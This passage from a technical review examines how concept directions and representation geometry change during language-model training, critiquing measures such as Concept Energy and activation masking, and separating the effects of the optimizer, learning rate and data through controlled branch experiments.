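In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) test which parts of an activation the model needs. At each checkpoint, they split the activations into components with standard methods such as singular value decomposition. They then learn a mask that gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty for keeping too much. They replace the original activations with the masked version, run the rest of the model on held-out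 text, and see how its predictions change.

They repeated this on seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo 1B, with four goals for the mask. The median results were as follows:

| Goal of the mask | Share of components kept | Error in activations | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| Preserve what a trained adapter can read from them | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 points |
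| Preserve the model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |
| Reconstruct the final checkpoint's activations | 28.6% | 1.006 | 2.68 points |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. The masks chosen to preserve predictions therefore discarded nearly all the variation in the activations, yet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This fits the finding that OLMo 2 could answer science questions without its ten axes of highest variance. Crosscoder training rewards reconstruction, so a crosscoder may devote many features to variation that has little effect on the output.

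The contrast between 6.6% and 73.0% depends partly on the penalty. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every goal, but the losses for these goals are on different scales. A fixed penalty removes more components when the loss from removing them is numerically small. They present the results as one operating point, not as the best possible trade-off for each goal. The smaller masks also preserved predictions somewhat less well.

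In the last row, a learned map converts the masked components of an earlier checkpoint into those of the final one. Like any flexible alignment, this map could hide a concept-specific change. The components also have no labels, so to apply the method to harmfulness, a researcher would have to find the ones that respond to harmful prompts and check whether the predictions depend on them both before and after a change of stage.

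## Testing whether the loss acts on a concept's directions

Probes, alignment and crosscoders all use activations, which reflect the training so far. Gradients add information about how the loss would change those activations at a given checkpoint. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and training pushes the activation the opposite way. If the gradient for some token is (0, 2), a small move along the second axis changes the loss by twice the distance moved, while a small move along the first axis doesn't change it. A probe might still read a concept perfectly from the first axis.

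In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang and colleagues use these gradients to define Concept Energy, a measure of how strongly the loss acts on a concept's subspace. Concept Energy can stay high long after a probe's score has levelled off, or fall while the score stays high.

### From gradients to Concept Energy

The calculation starts with a linear probe, fitted separately at each layer of each checkpoint. A probe for C classes has one weight vector per class. Adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so Wang and colleagues subtract the average weight vector from each. This leaves at most C − 1 independent directions, which span the concept subspace. The matrix U holds an orthonormal basis for that subspace. A probe for 16 parts of speech gives 15 directions, and a probe that predicts a single number,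 such as a word's log frequency, gives one.

The next step is to run ordinary text through the model and record the gradient g at N token positions. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

G = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ.

For example, the four gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The share of gradient energy, or squared length, that falls in the concept subspace is

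π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a concept on the first axis, π is 2/2.5, or 0.8.

The four gradients in this example cancel out because each has an opposite. Squaring discards the sign, so a high share means that the loss is sensitive to the concept's directions, not that it pushes all activations the same way along them.

A larger subspace captures more energy whatever it stands for. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions favours no axis over another, so on average it captures k/d of the energy. Wang and colleagues divide by this baseline to get what they call Optimization Engagement:

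OE = log₂(π / (k/d)).

A value of 0 means the average share for a random subspace, and each additional unit means twice as much. Finally, they subtract the score of a control task, which gives each word a random label:

Concept Energy = OE(real task) − OE(control task).

Suppose the part-of-speech subspace has 15 of 1,024 dimensions and captures a share of 0.04, while the control subspace captures 0.02. The random baseline is 15/1,024, or about 0.0146. The real task has an OE of log₂(0.04/0.0146), or about 1.45, and the control task has an OE of about 0.45. Concept Energy is the difference, 1.0.

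Because both subspaces have 15 dimensions, the baseline cancels in the subtraction, leaving the logarithm of 0.04/0.02. Shares of 0.004 and 0.002 would therefore also give 1.0, although both are far below the random baseline. Similarly, two of the syntactic concepts (the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence structure) had OE close to zero or negative, but their Concept Energy was mostly positive because the control tasks scored even lower. As with selectivity, studies should report both terms.

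### The effect of a change to the whole space

Concept Energy stays the same when training shifts, uniformly scales or rotates the whole representation space, as long as the later layers adjust to keep the model's output the same. A shift affects neither the gradients nor a refitted probe's weights. Uniform scaling multiplies all gradients by the same factor, which cancels because Concept Energy is a share. A rotation turns the gradients and the probe's weights together. Comparing Concept Energy across checkpoints therefore doesn't require a Procrustes fit.

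Uneven stretching affects Concept Energy even when the model's computation stays the same overall. Suppose a concept lies on one axis and its control on another, and each has half of the gradient energy, so Concept Energy is 0. If training triples the scale of the concept's axis and the next layer divides by three, a step along that axis must be three times as long to change the output by the same amount, so the gradient there shrinks to a third and its energy to a ninth. The concept's share of the energy falls to 0.1, the control's rises to 0.9, and Concept Energy drops to about −3.2.

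The control task doesn't correct for this, so showing that the loss acted on harmfulness in particular still requires measuring the Concept Energy of unrelated concepts at the same checkpoints.

### Energy peaks and probe scores in Pythia

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, with the step number roughly doubling each time. They estimated the AGOP from 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, with up to eight token positions from each. The 12 concepts came from three groups:

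- five word statistics, such as the log probability of a token given the previous one
- four syntactic properties, including part of speech
- three semantic properties: the type of a named entity, and broad categories of noun and verb meaning

Over the first 32 steps, Concept Energy was close to zero in most cases and positive in only 59% of the combinations of concept, layer and checkpoint for Pythia 1B. From step 64 onward, it was positive in 90%. The syntactic and semantic concepts mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. The word statistics fluctuated more, and several of them rose again late in training.

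The main hypothesis was that the loss starts to act on a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to decode. To test it, Wang and colleagues compared the timing of the earliest clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in selectivity, their measure of decodability. They treated the two events as simultaneous if less than half a checkpoint interval separated them. The energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia 410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia 1B.

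However, about 45% of the layer curves in each model had more than one peak, so the result depends on which event represents the curve. Wang and colleagues also tried the highest point of each curve, and the step by which the curve had accumulated half of its total positive area on a logarithmic time scale. The numbers of concepts for which energy came earlier, together with decodability, or later were:

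| Energy event | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total area | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

With the half-area definition, the order mostly disappears. That definition has its own bias, since a concept with sustained energy keeps adding area until the end of training, which moves the halfway point later. But choosing the first peak favours the hypothesis, because a curve that fluctuates a lot is likely to have an early peak by chance. The criteria for a clear peak don't prevent this, because they compare a peak's height with the range of its own curve, and even a small bump can qualify if the whole curve is low.

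The smoothest curves show little sign of the predicted order. Part of speech had a single peak in every layer of both models, and dependency relation, the grammatical link between two words, had one in about nine layers out of ten. Across these two concepts and two models, energy came before decodability in one case, at the same time in two and after it in one. By contrast, one of the longest leads in Pythia 410M was for the log probability of a token given the previous one, a concept with several peaks in 79% of layers. Its first peak came about 50 times earlier in training than the steepest rise in decodability.

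Part of that difference comes from the number of directions. In Pythia 410M, the gradient energy was concentrated in the equivalent of about 85 of the 1,024 dimensions, so a single random direction may capture much more or less than its expected share. Wang and colleagues calculate a typical random error in OE of 0.21 for a one-dimensional subspace, which is what each word statistic has, and 0.05 for the 15 dimensions of part of speech.

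There is somewhat better evidence that the loss acts on a concept's directions before behaviour changes. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia 410M, the energy peaked at about step 357 and decodability rose fastest at about step 297, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on agreement rose fastest later, around step 1,414. For word statistics, the energy always peaked before the model's predictions most resembled simple word counts. Only the comparison with word counts covers both models.

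The early peak in so many concepts could have a global cause, since effective rank in Pythia collapsed at around the same time. As with the shared onset of crosscoder features, the timing of one concept's peak is informative about that concept only if it differs clearly from the timing of the others.

### Robustness and the effect of centring

Wang and colleagues tested whether the results depended on details of the probes. Three of the checks used only part of speech in Pythia 410M:

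| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit separate probes on two halves of the data, one for energy and one for decodability | The two events still coincided; 23 of 24 layers had the same energy peak with either half |
| Use 4 to 12 directions instead of 15 | Median rank correlation with the full curve of at least 0.93 |
| Train the probes on 1/64 of the data | Peak OE tripled, but peak Concept Energy rose by only 6% |

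The last result is a good reason to subtract the control task, since doing so removed most of the distortion from poorly fitted probes. The checks show that the part-of-speech curve is reproducible, but they give little support to the claim about timing, because part of speech is the only concept for which energy didn't come first in either model.

A further check fitted the probes for all 12 concepts in Pythia 410M without the usual step of subtracting the mean activation first. Concept Energy with and without this step had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99, and the first peak still came earlier for 11 of the 12 concepts. The mean shared by all activations therefore doesn't explain the overall pattern.

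Centring the probes' targets mattered more. The average log probability of a token was −6.93, but the probe's constant term could move by only about 1.5 during its short training. Unless the average is subtracted first, the probe makes up the difference by aligning its weights with the mean activation. A control probe has little else to learn, so its direction mostly reflects this shared mean.

For the log probability of a token given the previous one, centring both activations and targets lowered the control task's OE from 0.65 to 0.13, which raised Concept Energy from 0.16 to 0.41. Training the probes without centring, an ordinary choice, had therefore let a global feature of the space hide more than half of the energy measured with centring.

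### Gradient energy and progress in training

Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy "should not be cited as evidence that the model uses a concept". A probe's subspace can contain information that merely accompanies the concept, and a gradient measures the effect of a small change, not the effect of removing the concept. Testing whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention, such as steering or deleting the subspace.

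High gradient energy along a concept's directions also doesn't guarantee that the model is learning along them. Gur-Ari (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient for a network's weights soon lies mostly in a small subspace where the loss curves most sharply. The title reflects the natural inference that learning happens in that subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested that inference on small networks, including a transformer trained on 1,000 film-review sentences. When they restricted each update to the dominant subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of each update that lay in that subspace, training worked as well as before, even though that part made up most of the update.

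Song and colleagues attribute the gradient's concentration in the dominant subspace to noise from training on small random batches. In their two-dimensional example, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), with its minimum at (0, 0). Suppose batch noise leaves the model at (0.01, 0.5). The gradient there is (10, 0.5), so over 99% of its squared length is along x, but nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along y. When Song and colleagues computed gradients on the full dataset instead, the concentration disappeared. *DOME* (2025) goes further and treats the dominant directions as a nuisance to filter out of training.

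These experiments concern weight gradients, whereas Concept Energy uses activation gradients, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it does show why a large share of energy can't be used as a measure of progress. An equivalent test for a concept would remove the part of each update that acts on the concept's subspace and check whether the probe still improves.

Another reason for caution is that the theory behind the AGOP uses gradients of the model's output, while Concept Energy uses gradients of the loss. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed the AGOP as an account of how networks learn features. In four image-classification tasks, the AGOP correlated above 0.97 with a matrix that summarizes which inputs the first layer's weights amplify.

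Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, prove a different relation for networks trained with weight decay. Once training has converged, a layer's weights W satisfy

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (∇ℓ) hᵀ,

where h is the layer's input on each of n examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. In networks trained on two image datasets, this formula generally matched the weights better than either version of the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which the output version's prediction was almost unrelated to the weights. What a layer learns depends on how gradients and activations combine, and Concept Energy measures only the gradients. Language models usually stop training before they converge, so the formula may not hold exactly for them either.

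### Token frequency and settled embeddings

Bernas and colleagues connect gradients to the shape of the whole space, in an argument that begins with word frequency. They measured how far each token's embedding typically lay from its average position across many checkpoints after warm-up, and found that this distance was smaller for frequent tokens. They interpret the distance as random movement around a settled position, with training holding frequent tokens more tightly in place.

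Part of the distance may instead come from rare tokens that haven't settled yet. A token that moves from 0 to 4 in steps of 1 has an average distance of 1.2 from its mean position, even though none of its movement is random. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) examined 339 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They found that frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of" reached their final arrangement sooner than rare words, which kept traces of their random starting positions.

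Papadimitriou and Prince found that the embeddings kept changing after they had acquired most of their linguistic structure, at around 15% of training. The words that moved most after that point were rare and often technical, and they moved closer to their own inflected forms. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) likewise reports that models learn rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones. A late change in a concept with rare vocabulary can therefore be ordinary word learning that has little to do with the new training stage.

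### Directions that activations already use

The second part of Bernas and colleagues' argument explains how such concentration could make the space anisotropic. They assume that, near any point, activations lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. When an activation moves a small distance t along this surface, it moves by about t in the tangent directions, which lie flat against the surface. Curvature also moves it away from those directions by an amount proportional to t². If t is 0.1 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the two movements are about 0.1 and 0.01.

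The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the gradient at its output and its input activation. The weights therefore tend to receive larger updates along directions in which the input varies more. Once the weights respond more strongly to those directions, later gradients along those directions may become even larger. Bernas and colleagues propose that this feedback gradually concentrates the representations along a few axes.

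They tested this on ten models, including OLMo 1B, three sizes of Pythia and two of EuroBERT. For each of 24 tokens per model, they fitted 4 to 12 directions to its activations in the first 30% of training. They then measured how much gradient energy fell in those directions, using different texts, and compared it with an equally large subspace at right angles to them. Some of the results were:

| Model and layer | Energy ratio, early training | Energy ratio, late training |
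|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT 610M, middle | 21.3 | 2.3 |
| EuroBERT 610M, last | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 1B, middle | 58.7 | 21.8 |
| OLMo 1B, last | 66.1 | 27.1 |

The fitted directions also accounted for more of the gradients' anisotropy than the comparison subspace did. Removing them from the early gradients in OLMo 1B's middle layer raised a standard isotropy score by 16%, while removing the comparison subspace lowered it by 0.1%. In late training, removing the fitted directions raised the score by only 2%, and in some of the last layers of other models the score fell slightly.

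This is good evidence that weight updates concentrate where activations already vary, at least early in training. It is much weaker evidence that the loss selects those directions. The measured gradient matrix is

B = Σ δ (x − μ)ᵀ,

where δ is the gradient at the layer's output, x is the input activation and μ is the mean activation. Activations appear in the formula, so directions fitted to activations have an advantage from the start. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along a fitted axis and 1 along the comparison axis, and δ is random noise. The expected energy ratio is still 100.

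The comparison subspaces match the fitted ones in size but not in variance. Shuffling δ among the tokens would give a better control because it would keep the variance and break any link with the loss. Concept Energy doesn't have this particular problem, since its gradients aren't multiplied by activations.

The decline late in training also has more than one explanation. Bernas and colleagues keep the early directions fixed, so the ratio would fall if the feedback weakened or if the whole space rotated away from those directions. Refitting the directions at the late checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

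A similar problem affects their measurements of individual embeddings. In early training of Pythia 1B, the updates to the token "to" had 129 times as much energy in its main directions as in random ones, compared with 2.6 times for the rarer token "gains". But the main directions came from the same series of positions as the updates, which practically guarantees a value above 1. The difference between common and rare tokens is more informative, though it isn't always large. In OLMo 1B, the rare token "robust" scored 14.9 and the common token "for" scored 16.2.

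### When a concept overlaps with the dominant axes

If the proposed feedback is real, global and concept-specific change are hard to separate even in principle, because the overall geometry would partly result from earlier concept learning. Learning about frequent words and contexts would create the dominant axes, and those axes would then shape what the model learns about everything else.

Overlap between a concept's direction and a dominant axis also complicates the measurement. Suppose a harmfulness direction is (0.8, 0.6), the first axis is dominant, and all gradients lie on that axis because the loss is adjusting something unrelated, such as formatting. The harmfulness direction captures 0.8², or 64%, of the gradient energy, more than the 50% expected of a random direction in two dimensions, but only because it overlaps the dominant axis.

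A researcher can check for this by removing the dominant axes from both the gradients and the concept subspace, then recalculating the share. In this example, nothing remains. A concept-specific effect would be more plausible if some energy remained and exceeded that of control concepts with a similar overlap. Removing the axes can also hide real learning, since a dominant axis may itself carry the concept.

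Bernas and colleagues can't tell from their results which case applies, because their fitted directions have no concept labels. They call the directions "concept-like" but don't test whether any of them represents harmfulness, truth or another recognizable idea. They also don't intervene on the feedback, so they don't show that tangent gradients cause anisotropy.

A researcher can compare two training stages using only the last checkpoint before the new stage, by computing gradients once with the old data and loss and once with the new ones, and using the same probe subspaces for both. Both gradients are computed at the same weights, so a shift, rotation or stretch of the representation space can't explain a difference between them. If the harmfulness subspace contains 1% of the gradient's energy on pretraining text and 3% on SFT data, while control concepts stay at 1%, the new loss initially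 acts unusually strongly on harmfulness. If the controls also rise to 3%, the increase isn't specific to harmfulness. How far the directions then move also depends on the optimizer and learning rate.

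## Separating optimizer, learning rate and data with controlled training runs

If the data and the learning rate change at the same step, you can't tell from saved checkpoints which change moved a concept direction. OLMo 2's mid-training introduces a new mix of filtered web text, mathematics and instruction data just as the learning rate begins a linear fall to zero. Every later checkpoint reflects both changes, so saving more checkpoints doesn't help. To separate the causes, a researcher has to retrain the model from the same starting point and change one thing at a time.

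Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, faced this problem with OpenCoder-1.5B. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for", Wilam recorded the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. The main training run keeps a constant learning rate up to two trillion tokens, and a side branch with a decaying rate splits off at 1.57 trillion. On that branch, the sets of neurons changed more slowly for all 169 constructs, but the data mix also changed at the fork, so Wilam doesn't attribute the slowing to the learning rate. Separating the two causes would require checkpoints trained on the old data with a decaying rate and on the new data with a constant rate.

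The main run also shows that a model's internals can keep changing within a training stage. Near the end, a construct's set of neurons still lost about 30 percentage points more of its members over 20,000 to 30,000 steps than measurement noise would explain. Loss mostly stayed flat on the constructs that Wilam could check, and linear probes still identified the constructs with over 99% accuracy. This is a good reason to measure how far concept directions turn within a stage, though it isn't direct evidence that they turn, because different neurons could come to write to the same direction in the residual stream.

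### Norm growth and weight decay

The optimizer alone can change a network's scale. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of the 220-million-parameter T5 model in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* and found that the norm, or length, of its weight vector grew with the square root of the number of training steps.

Their explanation is geometric. If each update is at right angles to the current weights, the squared lengths add up:

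‖θ_t‖² ≈ ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_t‖²,

where θ_t is the weight vector after t steps and each δ is one update. With updates of length 1, the norm is about 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400. T5's learning rate fell as 1/√t, which on this account kept the updates at a roughly constant length while the weights grew. The measurements mostly agree. The cosine similarity between updates and weights peaked at about 0.15 and then fell towards 0, though the updates did lengthen slightly. A different learning-rate schedule should give a different growth curve.

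Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of several trained models by 1,000 and compared the activations with the originals. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in the final layers of T5 and XLNet, but 0.65 in RoBERTa's. If all the weights grew by the same factor late in training, the activations of some models would therefore barely change direction. XLNet's score may overstate the similarity, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single coordinate dominates its final layer.

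The effect also depends on where the model normalizes its activations. OLMo 2 rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward block to a standard size before adding it to the residual stream. Doubling a block's last weight matrix would therefore barely change what the block adds to the stream, so growth in that matrix is a poor guide to the size of the activations.

Weight decay works against norm growth. At every step, OLMo 2 multiplies most weights by 1 − 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.0003, the factor is 0.99997, which would shrink a weight that received no other updates to about 5% of its size over 100,000 steps. In a simple model where each update has length sη, for some constant s, and is at right angles to the weights, growth and shrinkage balance when

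‖θ‖² = ηs²/0.2.

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would eventually halve the norm, with no change in the data.

Weight decay doesn't always stop the growth. In Merrill and colleagues' preliminary tests on small transformers, norms still grew at the usual decay strengths. Wilam found that the norms of three weight matrices in one layer of OpenCoder grew by 81% to 89% over pretraining, far less than the 22-fold increase that the square-root rule would give between the first and last checkpoints if the weights had started near zero. Successive updates partly cancelled each other, and did so more as training went on.

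Walsh and colleagues found that weight decay made token embeddings very small in the earlier OLMo recipe. Small embeddings produce large gradients in the early layers, because normalization magnifies any change to a short vector. OLMo 2 therefore exempts embeddings from weight decay. Models trained with and without this exemption would differ greatly in the scale of the early residual stream, whatever text they were trained on.

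Muon, a newer optimizer that developers use for the weight matrices of some large models, rescales each update so that its size hardly depends on the gradient's size. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) measured this in small transformers that learn modular addition (*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*). When the training loss was already about 0.00000015, Muon's updates stayed nearly constant in size while the gradients varied. The updates from AdamW, a standard optimizer that they used for the embeddings and output layer, varied strongly with the gradients. Muon can therefore keep making full-sized updates to the weights long after the model has learned its task.

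### Adam and shifted embeddings

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, can also move the average embedding away from the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives this from the output layer. For an activation h, the gradient pushes the correct token's embedding by (1 − p)h and every other token's embedding by −ph, where p is each token's own predicted probability. The pushes cancel because the probabilities add up to 1. With four equally likely tokens, for example, the push is 0.75h for the correct token and −0.25h for each of the other three. Plain gradient descent multiplies all the pushes by the same learning rate, so it leaves the average embedding unchanged.

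Adam divides each push by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, called the second moment. Frequent tokens have larger second moments, so Adam shrinks their pushes more. Suppose the correct token is frequent and Adam halves its push but leaves the others unchanged. The pushes then sum to 0.375h − 0.75h = −0.375h, so the average embedding moves away from h.

To test this, they built Coupled Adam, which replaces the separate second moments of the embeddings with their average over the vocabulary. Everything else about the training stays the same. With 20 billion tokens and three random seeds per model, the results were:

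| Parameters | Optimizer | Isotropy (1 is perfectly even) | Length of mean relative to typical embedding | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Adam | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| 125 million | Coupled Adam | 0.83 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| 355 million | Adam | 0.25 | 0.82 | 2.79 |
| 355 million | Coupled Adam | 0.95 | 0.02 | 2.75 |
| 760 million | Adam | 0.28 | 0.73 | 2.68 |
| 760 million | Coupled Adam | 0.94 | 0.01 | 2.65 |

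This is strong evidence that Adam causes the shift, because only the optimizer differs within each pair. Uneven token frequencies, the older explanation, are still necessary, but they shift the average only because Adam treats frequent and rare tokens differently. A new data mix with different token frequencies could therefore shift the embeddings through the optimizer, even at an unchanged learning rate. The experiment covers only embeddings, so it doesn't show how much of the anisotropy in middle-layer activations has the same cause.

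A shift like this can be large without affecting any prediction. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) subtracts the average output embedding μ from every output embedding after each training step. This subtracts the same amount, μ · h, from every token's score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 105, 104 and 103.

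That holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round large numbers more coarsely. If one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, the first should have a probability of 0.142. Rounding its score to 128 lowers this to 0.091. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. The standard models were the first to become unstable as the rate rose, while models with centred embeddings had no significant instability. A global shift can therefore affect whether training succeeds even if it is irrelevant to what the model has learned.

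### Learning rate and rotation in fine-tuning

The learning rate can also affect how far the residual stream rotates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each, including OLMo 1, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, on the same data at several learning rates. They held each rate constant after a warm-up so that the schedule wouldn't confound the comparison. At each checkpoint, they computed the average principal angle between the main axes of the fine-tuned and base models' activations.

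Higher learning rates gave larger angles even among checkpoints with the same fine-tuning loss. Along a single update, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the loss fell less than proportionally. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and turns the subspace by 1 degree, and a step twice as long lowers it by 0.16 and turns it by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes eight small steps, which turn the subspace by 8 degrees in total, or five large ones, which turn it by 10 degrees.

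This is better evidence for an effect of the learning rate than any comparison across a stage boundary, since neither the data nor the loss can explain the difference. But the models with higher learning rates, whose representations rotated more, also did worse on six tests of general ability at the same fine-tuning loss. So a change that comes from the learning rate can still involve losing something the model had learned.

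The effect may also carry over from one stage to the next. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate during pretraining leaves the model where the loss curves more sharply, and that fine-tuning then overwrites more of its earlier features. If a direction turns during SFT, part of that change could therefore be due to the pretraining learning rate schedule.

Equal loss is also weak evidence of similar geometry in pretraining. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2 variants at four peak learning rates for 300 billion tokens and then lowered each rate to zero. All four ended with about the same training loss. Rofin and colleagues' models differed in geometry at equal loss, so these variants might too.

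### Batch size, weight decay and effective rank

Kulkarni and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on individual settings. Their 108 models have 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and all trained on the same text collection, the Pile. The settings affected the effective rank of the unembedding matrix as follows:

| Setting | Values | Effect on effective rank |
|---|---|---|
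| Batch size | 32 to 512 | Larger batches raised it, mainly in smaller models |
| Weight decay | 0.01 to 0.5 | Stronger decay raised it |
| Peak learning rate | 0.1 to 100 times the recommended rate | Little change; slightly lower in small models, slightly higher in larger ones |
| Final learning rate | 0, 1% or 10% of the peak | Higher when the rate stopped at 10% |
| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion | More tokens raised it |

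Larger batches alone might explain the increase in the last result. To keep training short, Kulkarni and colleagues used the same number of steps for every token budget, so models trained on more tokens also had larger batches.

The effective rank of the final-layer activations varied little across all these settings. This is compatible with the three phases that Li and colleagues found within a single pretraining run. Kulkarni and colleagues compare finished models, which could each have gone through the same phases and ended with about the same effective rank. They also compute effective rank from singular values, which makes it less sensitive to the largest axes than Li and colleagues' version.

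Comparing finished models may not show how activations respond when a setting changes mid-run, as happens at a stage boundary. For instance, if halving the batch size caused a temporary drop in effective rank, the comparison could miss it.

### A four-stage curriculum for GPT-2

In *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?*, Fu (2025) followed a model across several stage boundaries by training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on reasoning questions in four stages of increasing difficulty. Fu also trained a baseline model on all the questions mixed together. At each checkpoint, Fu computed the share of variance in 1,000 activations that lay along the ten axes with the most variance, and averaged it over the layers.

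| | First three stages | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.49% | 97.55% |
| Curriculum | 96.60% | 97.68% |

The curriculum model's score jumped by 1.1 points at the last transition, when training reached the hardest questions, while the baseline's hardly changed. Fu suggests that the model first spreads out its representations to memorize surface patterns, then forms a more compact representation once it trains on multi-step problems.

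The baseline makes it unlikely that training time alone caused the jump, but it can't isolate the effect of the new questions. At the same transition, the peak learning rate fell from 0.00005 to 0.00002 and the batch size halved from 32 to 16. The baseline kept a constant learning rate of 0.00006. A second run with the same changes in learning rate and batch size, but with mixed questions, would have shown how much the difficulty mattered.

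Fu reports p-values below 10⁻¹² for the gap between the models, but this evidence is also weaker than it looks because the tests treat neighbouring checkpoints of a run as independent. Those checkpoints resemble one another, so the tests can't show that the jump would recur with another random seed. Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. For example, Fu counts 378 specialized attention heads at the end of the first stage, but GPT-2 of this size has only 144 heads.

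Even a reliable jump in this score would be weak evidence about concepts. If all the variance were in one layer, the score could rise from 96.60% to 97.68% because the ten largest axes gained 48% in variance while the other 758 didn't change, and a few outlier coordinates could cause that gain. Like effective rank, the score also doesn't depend on which directions carry the variance, so we can't use it to tell whether a direction for arithmetic rotated.

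### Four branches from one checkpoint

A better design starts from a single checkpoint, taken just before the boundary, and trains four copies of it. Two continue on the old data and two switch to the new data, with one copy in each pair trained at a constant learning rate and the other at a decaying rate. All four runs should have the same initial optimizer state, number of tokens, batch size and sequence length, and the concept should be measured on the same texts in each.

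Suppose a concept's drift, which is 1 minus the cosine between its aligned old direction and its new one, comes out like this:

| | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| New data | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Further training alone makes the direction drift by 0.05. The schedule adds 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the new data adds 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the two effects were additive, the last branch would drift by 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25. It drifts by 0.30, so the remaining 0.05 comes from combining them. A researcher with only the original run might attribute the whole 0.30 to the new data, although the data alone accounts for a sixth of it.

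The size of the combined effect depends on the scale. In this example, the decaying rate multiplies the drift by four and the new data doubles it. If these effects multiply, the last branch should drift by 8 × 0.05 = 0.40, but it drifts by only 0.30. Researchers should therefore publish all four numbers along with the split.

New data can change the whole space, as fine-tuning on cake recipes did, and a new schedule could affect some concepts more than others, so each branch needs control concepts to separate global from concept-specific change. Suppose the controls' average drifts are 0.04 (old data, constant rate), 0.19 (old, decaying), 0.05 (new, constant) and 0.20 (new, decaying). For the controls, the schedule again adds 0.15, so its effect is global in this case, while the new data adds only 0.01 and combining them adds nothing more. In the last branch, 0.10 of the target's drift is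 specific to the concept, and nearly all of that depends on the new data. Alignment has already removed any rotation of the whole space from these figures, so the researcher should also compare the size of the fitted rotation between branches.

Each branch needs several random seeds because even identical branches diverge when trained on the data in a different order. If drift varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the combined effect has a standard error of 0.04 with one seed per branch and about 0.023 with three. The 0.05 in the example would then be just over two standard errors from zero. Using the same data order for the constant and decaying branches should reduce the noise. All these seeds share one starting checkpoint, though, so the results may not hold for another pretraining run.

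The "constant" and "decaying" branches also need exact definitions. Olmo 3's learning rate jumps about sevenfold at the start of mid-training and then falls to zero, so its average over mid-training is about 3.5 times the rate at which pretraining ended. If the constant branch stayed at that final pretraining rate, the decaying branch could drift more because its average rate is higher. Another branch, held constant at the decaying schedule's average, would separate the effect of the higher average from the effect of the decay.

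Walsh and colleagues ran part of this design for OLMo 2 when they chose the mid-training data. They took a checkpoint after 4 trillion tokens and trained copies of it on different mixes for 50 billion tokens each, always with the same falling learning rate:

| Data for the extra 50 billion tokens | Multiple-choice average | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 28.5 |
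| Old pretraining mix | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text with code and reference works | 75.2 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web text with instruction data | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web text with mathematics | 75.7 | 52.0 |

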